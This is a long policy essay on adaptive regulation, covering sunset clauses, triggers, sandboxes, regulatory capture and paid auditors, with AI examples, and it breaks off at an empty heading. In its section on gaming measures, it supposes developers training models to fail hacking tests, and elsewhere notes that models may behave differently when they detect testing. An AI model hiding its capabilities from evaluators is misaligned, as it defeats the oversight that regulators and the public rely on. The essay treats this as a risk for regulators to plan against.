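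The worry that laws outlive their purpose has some basis. In 1975 California introduced a flammability test for furniture, and manufacturers across the country passed it by adding flame retardants, some of which were toxic. The state did not replace the test until 2013. Inertia was part of the reason, but the Chicago Tribune reported in 2012 that makers of the retardants had also funded a campaign group to defend the rule. An industry that profits from a bad rule can block its repeal, just as other industries block good rules.

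Others who doubt that legislation can keep up still want some governance in the meantime. *Governing Emerging Technology* (Thierer, 2022) recommends "soft law", such as guidelines and codes of conduct without legal force, as the second-best option. Governments can revise soft law quickly, but companies can ignore it. *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* (Marchant, 2020) concludes that no single approach will work and that governments should combine several imperfect ones.

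The case for waiting depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a regulator can ban a product now or wait three years to find out whether it is harmful. Let p be the chance that it is harmful and B the benefit that people would lose if the regulator banned a harmless product. If the product is harmful, waiting allows it to do damage H over the three years, and removing it afterwards costs K. Waiting has the lower expected cost if

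p(H + K) < (1 − p)B

If p is 10% and B is $100 million, the regulator should wait as long as H and K total less than $900 million. Dickinson and Frazier have reason to expect a large B, because a mistaken ban can last for decades. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to expect a large K. An expiry date on the ban would reduce B, because people would lose the benefits of a harmless product for only a few years.

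The formula assumes that the regulator will know the answer after three years. Whether it will depends on who does the research in the meantime. After the committee's verdict on leaded petrol, the United States waited about four decades and learned much less than it could have, because the companies that sold the lead controlled most of the research.

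## How can a rule be built to change?

In 1926 the US government could have allowed leaded petrol for five years, paid independent scientists to measure the lead in people's blood, and committed itself to a new decision at the end. That would have been adaptive regulation, which works as a repeating cycle:

1. Someone named in the rule collects evidence, such as blood samples.
2. A date or a measured result starts a review, or changes a duty directly.
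3. A named body keeps, tightens, loosens or ends the rule by a deadline.
4. Someone checks whether the change worked, which begins the next round of observation.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies because regulators know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. Regulators more often gather evidence before making a rule, then move on to the next one.

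### Promises to look again

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for US federal programmes that practise "planned adaptation", in which officials commit in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and systematically seek new facts for that review.

The researchers found 32 initiatives that supposedly involved revising old rules, but only five met the definition. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept those promises. Some agencies had changed rules without collecting new evidence. The highway safety agency, by contrast, published a series of studies on how well its rules worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

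The list of 32 programmes came from a legal survey and from asking lawyers and officials for examples, so it contained only programmes with some reputation for revising rules. Agencies probably plan adaptation for a much smaller share of all federal rules than the five out of 32 (16%) found here, though the survey is more than 15 years old.

The best-developed of the five programmes sets limits for six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each limit every five years. EPA staff summarise the research on a pollutant, a committee of outside scientists checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. The reviews changed what the agency regulated as well as how strictly. It first limited all airborne particles, then those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked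 the smaller particles more strongly to illness.

The programme also gave people a reason to do the research. Congress funded more work on particles than the EPA had requested, and scientists planned ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues cite estimates, which are very uncertain, that controls on particles account for about two-thirds of the benefits of all US federal regulation. But the EPA has often missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after being sued.

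In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are somewhat separate from those who change the rule. Air safety shows why. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. The board was part of the transport department until 1975, when Congress made it independent after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. It can only recommend changes, but authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport. Such independence can be fragile. In January 2025, the EPA dismissed every member of the committee that checks its air pollution science.

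Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid planned adaptation. Reviewing existing rules takes money from a small budget for new ones, and changing course can make an agency look weak. Companies may also object to spending money to comply with a rule that could soon disappear. McCray and colleagues note that where planned adaptation exists, someone outside the agency usually imposed it.

### Rules with dates in them

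The simplest trigger for reviewing a rule is a set date. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, found US statutes that require reviews at fixed intervals of one to eight years, and others that only require them "from time to time". They also found, preliminarily, that agencies are more likely to carry out reviews when a statute specifically requires them. Reviews should be more frequent when the evidence changes quickly and less frequent when reviewing or changing a rule costs a lot, but hardly anyone has studied which interval works best.

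Agencies can avoid reviewing their rules when the law requiring review is vague. A 1980 law requires them to review, within ten years, rules with a "significant" effect on a "substantial" number of small businesses and other small organisations. Nobody had defined those words clearly, so agencies could interpret them in ways that exempted many rules. In *Periodic Retrospective Review*, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an advisory body, recommends that agencies publish their review plans and explain what information they considered. Outsiders could then at least see when an agency had skipped a review.

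A sunset clause is harder to ignore than a scheduled review, because the rule expires unless the legislature renews it. Canada's first Bank Act, passed in 1871, required regular revision. Governing's *Closing the Policy Lag in Changing and Challenging Times* praises the Act's drafters for treating the law as a prototype and argues that permanent laws encourage people to invest in ways of gaming them.

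US states tried sunset clauses on a large scale. In 1976 Colorado passed a law under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them, and about 35 other states adopted similar laws within a few years. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and mostly closed minor boards. Texas kept its system, and since 1977 it has abolished about 40 agencies and merged around 50 more. These figures show that sunset reviews can close agencies, but not whether the surviving ones now make better rules.

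Sunset clauses can also fail in opposite ways, by letting a law lapse by default or by letting a temporary one become permanent. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, regardless of the evidence on its effects. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses the state's doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to keep it open. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 of them permanent.

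A sunrise clause delays a duty until a set date or until a condition is met. It gives companies time to prepare and lets legislators agree on a duty before anyone has to bear its cost. But legislators can postpone the date, as the EU did with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### Who decides when the trigger goes off?

In a 2019 draft paper, Bennear and Wiener distinguished discretionary adjustment, in which officials review the evidence and decide whether to change a rule, from automatic adjustment, in which a formula set in advance changes it. Scheduled reviews are discretionary. US stock markets use an automatic rule. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index triggers a 15-minute halt in trading. This happened four times in March 2020.

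Automatic adjustment is fast and leaves little room for argument when it takes effect, but it also applies when the formula is wrong. Officials with discretion can account for things nobody foresaw, but they may act late or not at all.

| Tool | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Legislature, if it wants to keep the rule | The whole rule ends without renewal |
| Sunrise clause | Nobody, once the date or condition is set | A new duty begins |
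| Scheduled review | Agency or advisory body | Often nothing, until someone acts on the findings |
| Delegated act | European Commission | Lists, thresholds and other details |
| Automatic trigger | Whoever measures the result | A duty begins, ends or becomes stricter |
| Sandbox | Regulator and volunteer companies | Guidance first, perhaps rules later |
| Experimentalist governance | Local bodies and a central one | Local methods, then common goals |

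A delegated act lies between an ordinary amendment and an automatic change. The Commission drafts it, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block it. Under the AI Act, they normally have three months to object. The process is much faster than passing a new law, but Schrepel's audit in *Adaptive regulation* found that it cannot be used to change core definitions.

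The Commission can also be late with the details. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted the implementing acts (binding rules on how to apply the law) meant to guide countries in setting up sandboxes. The deadline for opening the sandboxes was four months away.

Triggers based on computing power are attractive because a developer can roughly predict how much computing a training run will use before it starts. But computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, three times the AI Act's threshold, would need 10²⁵ after one year and about 3 × 10²⁴ after two. An equally capable model could then escape the heaviest duties unless the Commission lowered the threshold or designated the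 model individually.

A capability trigger is a more direct measure of what matters, but somebody has to build the tests, and a developer learns the result only after training the model. A law could use both triggers by requiring the tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power and basing the developer's other obligations on the results.

### Trying things out under supervision

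Some tools let a regulator learn from a small number of users before millions are exposed. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes adaptive licensing for medicines. The regulator approves a drug earlier, but only for patients for whom the likely benefits justify the risks. It then tracks those patients through registries and electronic health records, and updates the drug's licence and label based on the results. Under traditional licensing, many patients take a drug after approval without anyone systematically recording how they fare. Doctors have little incentive to report side effects, because they must first suspect the treatment they chose and then find time to file a report.

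Regulatory sandboxes apply a similar idea to products such as payment apps and AI systems. A firm tests its product, often under relaxed rules, while the regulator observes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first in 2016, and according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, the model spread to more than 70 jurisdictions.

Sandboxes appear to have helped financial firms. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that they reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment in financial technology. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Cornelli and colleagues estimated that British firms raised about 15% more capital after joining a sandbox. Investors may have learned more about these firms from the regulator's supervision, or simply treated admission as an endorsement. These findings do not show that customers were safer or that regulators wrote better rules afterwards.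 Marcelin also cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

The AI Act requires every EU country to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, which found that only Spain had one running. Five countries were building theirs, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. (These figures leave one of the 27 members unaccounted for.) The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) still counted only one in May 2026. *Unlocking Innovation AI Regulatory Sandboxes Across the EU* also treats Denmark's as operational, but that sandbox focuses on data protection and did not yet cover compliance with the AI Act.

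The original deadline was August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act and moved it to 2 August 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment also lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025, and the Spanish authority used the experience to publish useful guidelines that December. But sandboxes are voluntary, and firms with the most worrying products have the least reason to let a regulator examine them. Some firms also fear that a sandbox will not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as those on medical devices. If countries compete for participants, firms may choose the least demanding sandbox.

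The lessons then have to reach someone who can change the rules. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* traces the path from companies, through national authorities and other intermediate bodies, to the Commission. One company's results are not enough to justify changing an EU law, so the intermediate bodies have to combine results from many companies, which they can do only if the companies' tests are comparable. The AI Office, which will help interpret the evidence, is part of the Commission, whereas Congress separated air crash investigators from the regulator.

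### Many local experiments

*Learning from Difference* (2008), by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, describes experimentalist governance, a system whose purpose is to learn from differences between local approaches. Central and local bodies agree on a broad goal and how to measure progress. Local bodies choose their own methods, but must report their results and defend them in comparison with other local bodies' results. Central and local bodies then revise the goals, measures and methods based on what they have learned, and repeat the process.

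Local bodies may prefer to hide poor results, so the centre can threaten to impose a rule that nobody likes on those that refuse to take part. Without such a threat, reporting can become a formality. Critics of the EU's employment strategy, an early example of such reporting, found that some governments used their reports mainly to present policies they already had.

EU water policy shows that a system of this kind can organise learning and still miss its goal. A law passed in 2000 aimed for good conditions in Europe's waters by 2015, and national experts compared their methods so that "good" would mean roughly the same in each country. By 2018 only about 40% of rivers, lakes and coastal waters had reached good ecological condition. The figure might have been lower without the law, but this can't be checked because there is no comparable Europe without it.

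National AI sandboxes could work this way if a dozen countries tested similar hiring software under different conditions and published the results. With one or two in operation, there is little to compare. US states have different AI laws, but no central body requires them to measure the same outcomes, so Congress could not easily tell whether California's law or Colorado's protects people better.

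### One rule from start to finish

Suppose a government fears that AI models will soon help criminals break into hospital computers. Experts write 100 hacking tasks, and a new law requires every large developer to test its best model on them each month and report the results to an agency. The law also includes:

- a trigger, under which an independent laboratory has one month to repeat the tests once a model solves 35 tasks;
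- an interim duty, under which the developer must limit the model's hacking abilities to customers whose identity it has checked, as soon as the laboratory confirms the result;
- a deadline, which gives the agency six months from then to make the duty permanent, change it or end it, and to publish its reasons;
- a replacement clause, under which the agency must introduce harder tests within six months of a model solving 80 tasks;
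- an expiry date after five years, with an independent evaluation due a year earlier.

The best model solves 11 tasks at first and three more each month.

| Month | Tasks solved | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | Reporting begins |
| 8 | 35 | The laboratory repeats the tests |
| 9 | 38 | The interim duty begins |
| 15 | 56 | The agency must decide |
| 23 | 80 | Work on harder tests begins |
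| 29 | 98 | The new tests are due |
| 48 | – | The independent evaluation is due |
| 60 | – | The law expires unless the legislature renews it |

For six months after month 9, the agency collects misuse reports from developers and attack records from hospitals. It finds that the identity checks have stopped many criminals but also locked out small hospitals, which wanted to use the model to test their own defences. In month 15 it makes the duty permanent and adds a fast way for hospitals to get access.

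Suppose that a year later, attacks on hospitals have fallen by 30% at home and by 28% in a neighbouring country that has no such law. The duty probably explains little of the fall, and the legislature would want to know this before renewing the law.

The interim duty applies automatically while the agency decides whether to impose a permanent one. Otherwise, developers could sell a model without restrictions while its score rose from 38 to 56. The agency has a deadline because a measure meant to last six months could otherwise stay in place for years without anyone defending it. The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses that deadline. In this law, the interim duty continues, because ending it would reward anyone who managed to slow the agency down, but an affected company or hospital can ask a court to order a decision.

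### Where to set the trigger

Suppose the interim duty costs developers and honest users $10 million a month and, once models become dangerous, prevents losses of $50 million a month. Models become dangerous at a score of 50, though nobody knows this, and the best model reaches that score in month 13.

In this example, if the duty begins at a score of 20, it starts in month 3, ten months too early, and costs $100 million over those months without preventing anything. If it begins at 80, it starts ten months too late. Criminals cause $500 million in losses during the delay, while developers and users save $100 million, so society is $400 million worse off, four times the loss from starting too early.

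The legislature has to choose without knowing the true danger point. Let p be the chance that models are already dangerous, L the monthly loss that the duty would then prevent, and c its monthly cost. The duty is worth having if

pL > c

or p > c / L. Here that means p > 10 / 50, or 20%. If experts think the danger is equally likely to begin anywhere between scores of 30 and 70, the chance that it has begun reaches 20% at a score of 38. The laboratory needs a month to confirm a result, during which the score rises by three, so the trigger should be 35.

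The answer depends heavily on how well the duty works. If it prevented only half the losses, L would be $25 million, p would have to exceed 40%, and the duty should begin at 46.

A low trigger causes other problems that the formula leaves out. If 12 developers reached it in the same month, the agency would have to make 12 decisions six months after the duties began. People may also change their behaviour because they expect a trigger. In January 2016, China began halting its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% move in a major share index, and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Trading closed early on two of the first four days. Regulators suspended the system that week, and many observers believed that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them.

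### When the measure stops working

To avoid the duty in the invented law, a developer can train its model to fail the hacking tasks, or test it without the tools that paying customers receive. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. US regulators exposed this in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road.

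The laboratory could likewise keep some tasks secret and test the version that customers use. Under the law as written, it never examines models that score just below the trigger. It could test these too, because several models stuck at 33 or 34 for months would be suspicious. Gaming can also raise scores. A model that has seen the answers in training may solve 40 tasks without being able to break into a real hospital, and the false alarm would impose needless burdens.

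The tests reach their ceiling in month 30, after which two models could both solve all 100 tasks even if one is far more capable. METR's time horizons have a similar problem above 16 hours. The replacement clause leaves only a month to spare, so the law should also specify what happens if the new tests are late. The safest default is to treat any model that solves more than 80 of the old tasks as having passed the trigger.

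New tests also produce scores that can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The laboratory could link the two by running old and new tasks on the same older models. If models that solved 35 of the old tasks solve about six of the new ones, six would be a reasonable new trigger. But the agency would have to check this with several models, because one model's strengths may happen to suit the new tasks.

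*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* counts circumvention, along with political backlash, among what it calls "reactive" risks. The paper recommends preparing to cope with such reactions as well as trying to prevent them. In the invented case, criminals might switch to an open model from abroad, whose developer reports nothing to the agency. Hospitals would therefore need backups and practice in treating patients without their computers, even if the domestic law worked well.

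The paper treats extreme "tail" risks separately. It advises regulators to specify them first and use scenarios to anticipate them. Suppose that once models are dangerous, there is also a 1% chance each month of an attack that costs $20 billion, which the duty would prevent. This adds $200 million to the expected monthly loss, so L rises to $250 million and the duty becomes worthwhile at p = 4%. The duty should then begin at a score of about 32 instead of 38.

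Even an early trigger helps only if the warning comes before the disaster. The EPA could revise its limits on particles because air pollution harms people every year and leaves a record to study. If the first dangerous model could cause an irreversible catastrophe within days of its release, a month of laboratory tests begun after release would be too slow. The law would have to require that the tests be finished before the model is released.

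## Does a rule that is easy to revise invite capture?

The hypothetical law on hacking tests would give developers at least three chances in five years to ask for weaker requirements: when the agency decides on the permanent duty, when it writes harder tests, and when the legislature votes on renewal. Each revision lets officials correct mistakes, but it also creates another chance to lobby, which favors the side that can afford to take part every time.

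### The price of turning up

Suppose a weaker version of a safety rule is worth $100 million a year to an industry, and a public-interest group must spend $3 million on experts and lawyers each time it contests the rule. Over ten years, the industry has $1 billion at stake however often officials decide, but the group spends $3 million if they decide once and $15 million if they decide every two years.

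The industry also has to pay for five rounds, but it could spend $20 million on each and still risk only a tenth of what it stands to gain. The group has to raise its money from people who each have a few dollars at stake.

Suppose also that the industry gets the weaker rule half the time when the group contests it and 90% of the time when nobody does.

| Arrangement over ten years | Industry's expected gain |
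|---|---|
| One decision, contested | $500 million |
| Five decisions, all contested | $500 million |
| Five decisions, but the group can afford only three | $660 million |
| Five contested decisions, with evidence that helps the group after the first | $340 million |
| The same evidence, but the group can afford only the first three | $580 million |

If the group can contest every round, five decisions are no worse on average than one, and they make the worst outcome much less likely. The chance that the weak rule lasts all ten years falls from 50% with a single decision to about 3% with five independent ones.

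The last two rows allow for learning, which is the reason for revising rules. Evidence collected under the rule cuts the industry's chance of winning a contested round from 50% to 30%. This helps the public a great deal if the group can keep using the evidence. If the group runs out of money after three rounds, the industry does better than under a rule that nobody could revise.

### Shorter favours are worth less

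A short term also limits the damage from a captured decision. If a weak rule is worth $100 million a year to an industry, a ten-year term brings it $1 billion, but a two-year term brings it only $200 million before it has to win the rule again.

Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that interest groups will pay less for a temporary law than for a permanent one, so total lobbying might fall. But cheaper laws may also attract smaller groups that could not afford to seek a permanent favour, and the extra competition could leave society worse off. He calls these calculations highly speculative.

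The hope that repeated votes will protect the public dates back at least to the US Constitution, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that each new vote would let the opposition warn the public of any abuse. A coalition acting against the public would also have to hold together through several votes. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven, because legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law. Hamilton was also writing about a standing army, which people were likely to notice, whereas few voters would notice a change in how a laboratory scores hacking tasks.

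Repeated decisions could also make lobbyists more honest, since legislators can punish a company that misled them last time, but only if someone discovers the deception before the next decision.

Gersen recommends temporary laws for new and uncertain risks, with some caveats. One is that companies may put off complying with a costly duty if they expect it to lapse. The duty then appears not to work, and legislators let it lapse when they should have kept it. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and disputes that sunset clauses tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility.

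### Tax breaks that kept being renewed

The United States has had temporary tax breaks for decades, and Congress has renewed so many of them together that people call them "tax extenders". Each expiry date is a chance for Congress to check whether a tax break works. Sherlock (2022) reports in *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including “Tax Extenders”)* that Congress often extends them without systematic review, and that recent packages have generally included all or nearly all of those about to expire.

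The Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders* points out that the large number of extenders makes Congress less likely to judge each on its merits. An agency that had to revise 50 rules every two years might have the same problem.

Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it 16 times over the next 33 years, by the Tax Policy Center's count, before making it permanent in 2015. Chang (2018), in *Nothing is Certain Except Death and Taxes*, tested whether investors ever doubted that Congress would renew the credit. If they had, shares of companies that claimed it should have risen unusually fast when a renewal bill appeared or became law.

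He examined ten extensions between 1996 and 2015, using 15 estimates for each date. On the days presidents signed the extensions, 14% of the estimates showed a statistically significant effect, which is not reliably more than the 10% that chance would produce. On the days the bills first went to committee, the share was well below 10%. Investors therefore seem to have treated the credit as more or less permanent, although it may also have been too small a part of some companies' value to move their share prices.

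A good evaluation can lead Congress to let a tax break expire, but legislators are free to ignore its findings. The Government Accountability Office found that tax credits for ethanol fuel duplicated an existing fuel mandate and did not increase consumption, and Congress let them lapse after 2011. But as Gersen recounts, Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring.

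The beneficiaries of tax extenders did lobby. *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the GE Loophole*, by the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, reports that companies and trade associations that lobbied on extenders spent $2.9 billion lobbying Congress during the period it studied. That total covers every subject they lobbied on, and it doesn't show how much they spent on tax breaks or whether the lobbying changed any votes.

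This record is only a rough guide to safety rules. Congress made many of the tax breaks temporary because budget rules made a short extension easier to pay for, not to learn from them. Still, companies usually won the new vote they needed each time to keep their tax breaks. If a safety rule expires unless legislators renew it, the companies it binds only have to block one renewal vote to end it.

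### What happens if nobody agrees

The effect of a sunset clause therefore depends on what replaces the expired law. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators find the permanent policy that would apply without the temporary one acceptable. In the hacking case, developers would accept having no rule, so they could offer to support renewal only in exchange for a higher trigger. Legislators who feared attacks on hospitals might have to agree.

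If the interim duty instead stayed in force until the legislature voted to replace it, developers who wanted it changed would need to win a majority rather than just block one. But the law would then be effectively permanent, and a mistaken duty could last for decades, as the Delaney Clause has.

A sunset clause also helps a law pass. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) studies bills in one US Congress and estimates that including a sunset clause raises the chance of passage by 60% on average, but by only about 20% for bills that had one. Legislators may add sunsets to bills that are already in trouble, so simply comparing bills with and without them would mislead. The study therefore uses differences in how many children legislators have, which works only if family size affects whether a bill passes solely through the choice of a sunset, and that is hard to verify. If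 the estimate is roughly right, a sunset could help a stalled AI bill through Congress, but it would help a bill that favours the industry just as much.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

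When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave mainly practical reasons. It said that the technical standards were late, that some countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules, and that companies needed time to prepare. It also wanted to lower companies' costs and make Europe more competitive. The standards bodies had in fact missed their original deadline of April 2025.

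Industry had asked for a delay too. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, published a letter calling for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman promptly ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. It may have given in to pressure from companies, some national governments and the United States, or it may have waited for the standards until it was clear they would not be ready in time.

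More than 120 civil society groups called the wider Omnibus package, which also covered data protection, a historic retreat from digital rights. The delay to the AI rules disadvantages people whom high-risk systems assess in the meantime. For example, someone whom hiring software wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original timetable promised. The delay also favored companies that had put off preparing over those that had already spent money on it.

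By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the shift and the industry's intention are well documented, but the industry's effect on the shift is not, because the late standards might have led to a delay anyway. Companies also had some influence over the official reason for the delay, because they were strongly represented on the standards committee.

The Commission had wanted the duties to begin a set time after it declared the standards ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, which gave companies more certainty and removed a reason to delay the standards. The legislators also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that create intimate images without consent, so reopening the Act strengthened one protection while delaying others.

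### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that does not require a pause if the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, this would protect nobody. It also said that governments had been slow to act. Testing models had proved less conclusive than it had hoped, it said, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports instead of stopping.

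Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would be expensive, and that Anthropic had dropped it just as competition intensified. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow slowly and never trigger a warning.

Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, but it already applied in 2023, when the company made the promise. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is.

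The company that had to obey the rule could also revise it, so it had no need to lobby anyone. This was not regulatory capture, since no regulator was involved. California's SB 53 partly writes this arrangement into law. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They can still rewrite those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which lets the public see the change but not prevent it.

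### Safeguards and what they cost

If a law states in advance what result will change a duty, companies have less to argue about when that result occurs. They will still lobby over the trigger while legislators are writing the law, but they may not yet know which of them it will hurt. The drawback is that officials cannot stop a trigger that goes off for the wrong reason. One compromise is to make the measurement easy to update but the duty hard to remove. For example, an agency could replace outdated hacking tasks on its own authority, while only the legislature could end the identity checks. A later legislature can still override any trigger, as the EU's postponement showed.

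**A heavier burden of proof for loosening.** Since 1987, US law has barred the Department of Energy from weakening an efficiency standard for household appliances once it has set one. A milder version would require stronger evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it. Let p be the chance that loosening is safe, H the harm if it is not, and C the cost of keeping a rule that nobody needs. Loosening is worthwhile if

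p > H / (H + C)

If H is $400 million and C is $100 million, officials should be at least 80% sure that loosening the rule is safe before they do it, and they should tighten the rule once the chance of danger exceeds 20%. The gap between the two percentages reflects the cost of each mistake, so it should be smaller for rules whose failure would do little harm.

Strict rules do not always serve the public. Makers of flame retardants profited from California's strict furniture flammability test, and a heavier burden of proof for loosening rules would have helped them defend it. Rules that can only get stricter may also favour large companies that can afford to comply, which was Stigler's original worry.

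Under the EU's digital laws, companies that want to prevent a revision can concentrate on the Commission, since only it can propose one. A separate, independent body could publish its own proposals and oblige the regulator to answer them by a deadline, much as US air crash investigators do with their recommendations. This body would have no rule of its own to defend, but it would add months to each revision and recruit from the same small pool of AI experts as the companies. A hostile government could also dismiss its members, as happened to the EPA's air pollution advisers.

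Publishing officials' contacts with industry is the cheapest safeguard. Researchers could show how heavily industry dominated the Commission's meetings on AI only because senior members had to register those meetings. Publishing the wording that each company requested would be even more useful, since anyone could compare it with the final rule. Officials may respond by moving sensitive conversations to places where nobody keeps a record, and companies may share less technical information if competitors can read it. Publication also does little for groups that cannot afford to read the documents and reply.

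Most US states pay an official advocate to represent households when electricity companies apply to raise prices. These cases come up every few years, so the advocate faces the same problem as the group in the invented example. California also requires utilities to reimburse outside groups that contribute substantially to a decision.

In that example, $6 million would pay for the two rounds that the group had to miss. This would reduce the industry's expected gain by $160 million, or by $240 million if the group also had the helpful evidence. The industry might respond by spending more, so the real effect would probably be smaller, but the advocate would be worth the money even if it achieved much less. The main difficulty is deciding what the public wants, since hospitals locked out of a useful model and patients afraid of an attack may need different advocates. A government that dislikes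 what an advocate says can also cut the advocate's budget.

Revision creates uncertainty even with these safeguards. A hospital that buys an AI system to use for ten years has to plan around rules that may change five times. Legislators can let existing products follow the old rule for a few years after each change, but if officials tightened the rule because those products were dangerous, patients would remain exposed to them during those years.

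## Who should check the companies, and who should pay the checkers?

An official deciding whether to loosen a rule needs to know what the companies' products can do. If her agency has no experts of its own, she must ask the company or rely on an auditor whom the company pays. Relying on the company's own staff failed badly with the 737 MAX. An outside auditor who wants to be hired again also has a reason to please the company.

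### Ratings that the seller paid for

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, to judge how safe the securities were. Many pension funds and insurers could buy only highly rated ones. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and then hire the one with the most favourable view.

Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The conflict of interest was one cause. Another was that the agencies' models underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could have made too. But an agency that tightened its models risked losing business to a less strict competitor.

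Official recognition did not solve the problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recognised certain rating agencies since 1975, but Congress gave it real power to supervise them only in 2006. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security, so that banks could no longer choose their own. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

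An auditor's incentives come down to a simple comparison. Let R be the future fees it would lose by reporting a violation honestly, q the chance that someone exposes a false report, and V the business it would then lose. Honesty pays if

qV > R

Suppose an auditor would lose $10 million of a client's business by reporting honestly, and $100 million if it were caught making a false report. If the chance of being caught is 5%, a false report costs the auditor $5 million on average and saves it $10 million. A reform can raise the chance of being caught, or it can reduce the business an auditor loses by reporting honestly by taking the choice of auditor away from the client.

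### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. A lottery decided which factories kept the old system and which joined the new one. In the new system:

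- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factory did not;
- independent engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

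The factories' emissions also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. This was modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or the re-checks mattered most. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

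### Chimneys and language models

Central payment would be the easiest of these features to apply to AI. A state could charge each large developer a fee and pay the auditors itself.

Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. If only three organisations can examine a leading model and two of them already do business with its developer, only one can be assigned without a conflict of interest.

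Re-checks are the hardest part. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney, follow a standard method and compare the result with a legal limit, but no such method exists for measuring how dangerous a model is. Test scores depend on the instructions, tools and time testers give the model, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Two honest teams can therefore get different results, and a bonus for matching the second team's result might only teach auditors to guess what others will find.

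Some parts of an AI audit are still easy to repeat. A second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, or look in the company's records to see whether it did the checks it promised. Random re-checks could start with these parts, leaving experts to disagree openly about broader judgments of risk.

### Competing private regulators

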